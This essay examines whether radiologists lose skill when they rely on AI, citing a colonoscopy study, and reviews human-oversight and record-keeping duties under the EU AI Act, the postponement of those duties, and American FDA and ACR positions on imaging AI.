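People who use AI may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

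The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Colonoscopy requires the doctor to steer the camera, so the size of the effect may differ for radiologists. The result is still a good reason to check for the same problem in radiology.

Loss of skill is different from automation bias. A radiologist who misses a cancer because the AI left it unmarked might still find it with the AI turned off, while one who has lost skill would miss it either way. To distinguish the two problems, the hospital needs unaided readings, which reviewers provide when they record their own reading before seeing the AI's draft. The hospital can compare these readings on seeded cases of similar difficulty every few months, starting before it introduces the AI.

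This comparison won't work for trainees who have always used AI, because they have no earlier performance without it to compare. A hospital could instead give them a test set that trainees took before AI arrived. Requiring some unaided reading during training seems a sensible precaution, though it would use up some of the time that AI saves.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes most diagnostic imaging software as high-risk. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

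These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI covered by product-safety laws, including the law on medical devices.

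Medical devices may end up outside these rules. The Commission proposed reforming the device law in December 2025. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that a parliamentary committee has largely kept the proposal. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies warns that the reform would remove medical devices from the AI Act's requirements. Its members test and certify products, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

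Article 14 lets a person overrule an AI system but doesn't specify what should happen when two qualified people disagree about its output. Its closest rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If the two disagree, no one may act on the match, as when a screening programme recalls a woman only if both readers recommend it.

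The Act's minimum period for keeping records is also short. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. An English screening programme would need to keep its logs for more than three years, until most women had returned for their next screening, to learn whether its readers had been right to overrule the AI.

American device law has no direct equivalent of Article 14. The FDA reviews imaging AI for a stated use, and developers must supply instructions that explain how to use it and how it performed in testing. Developers and hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. A disagreement between a radiologist and a model does not by itself have to be reported.

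The regulatory status of models that draft whole reports is less settled. The American College of Radiology wrote in 2026 that the FDA did not regulate imaging models with such broad output for patient care, and that nobody was marketing them for that use in the United States. It recommends additional local oversight for models outside FDA regulation, including those a hospital develops itself. It also notes that some states may require radiologists to report an AI's output. The College asks each practice to consider whether radiologists should also record when they disagree with that output.
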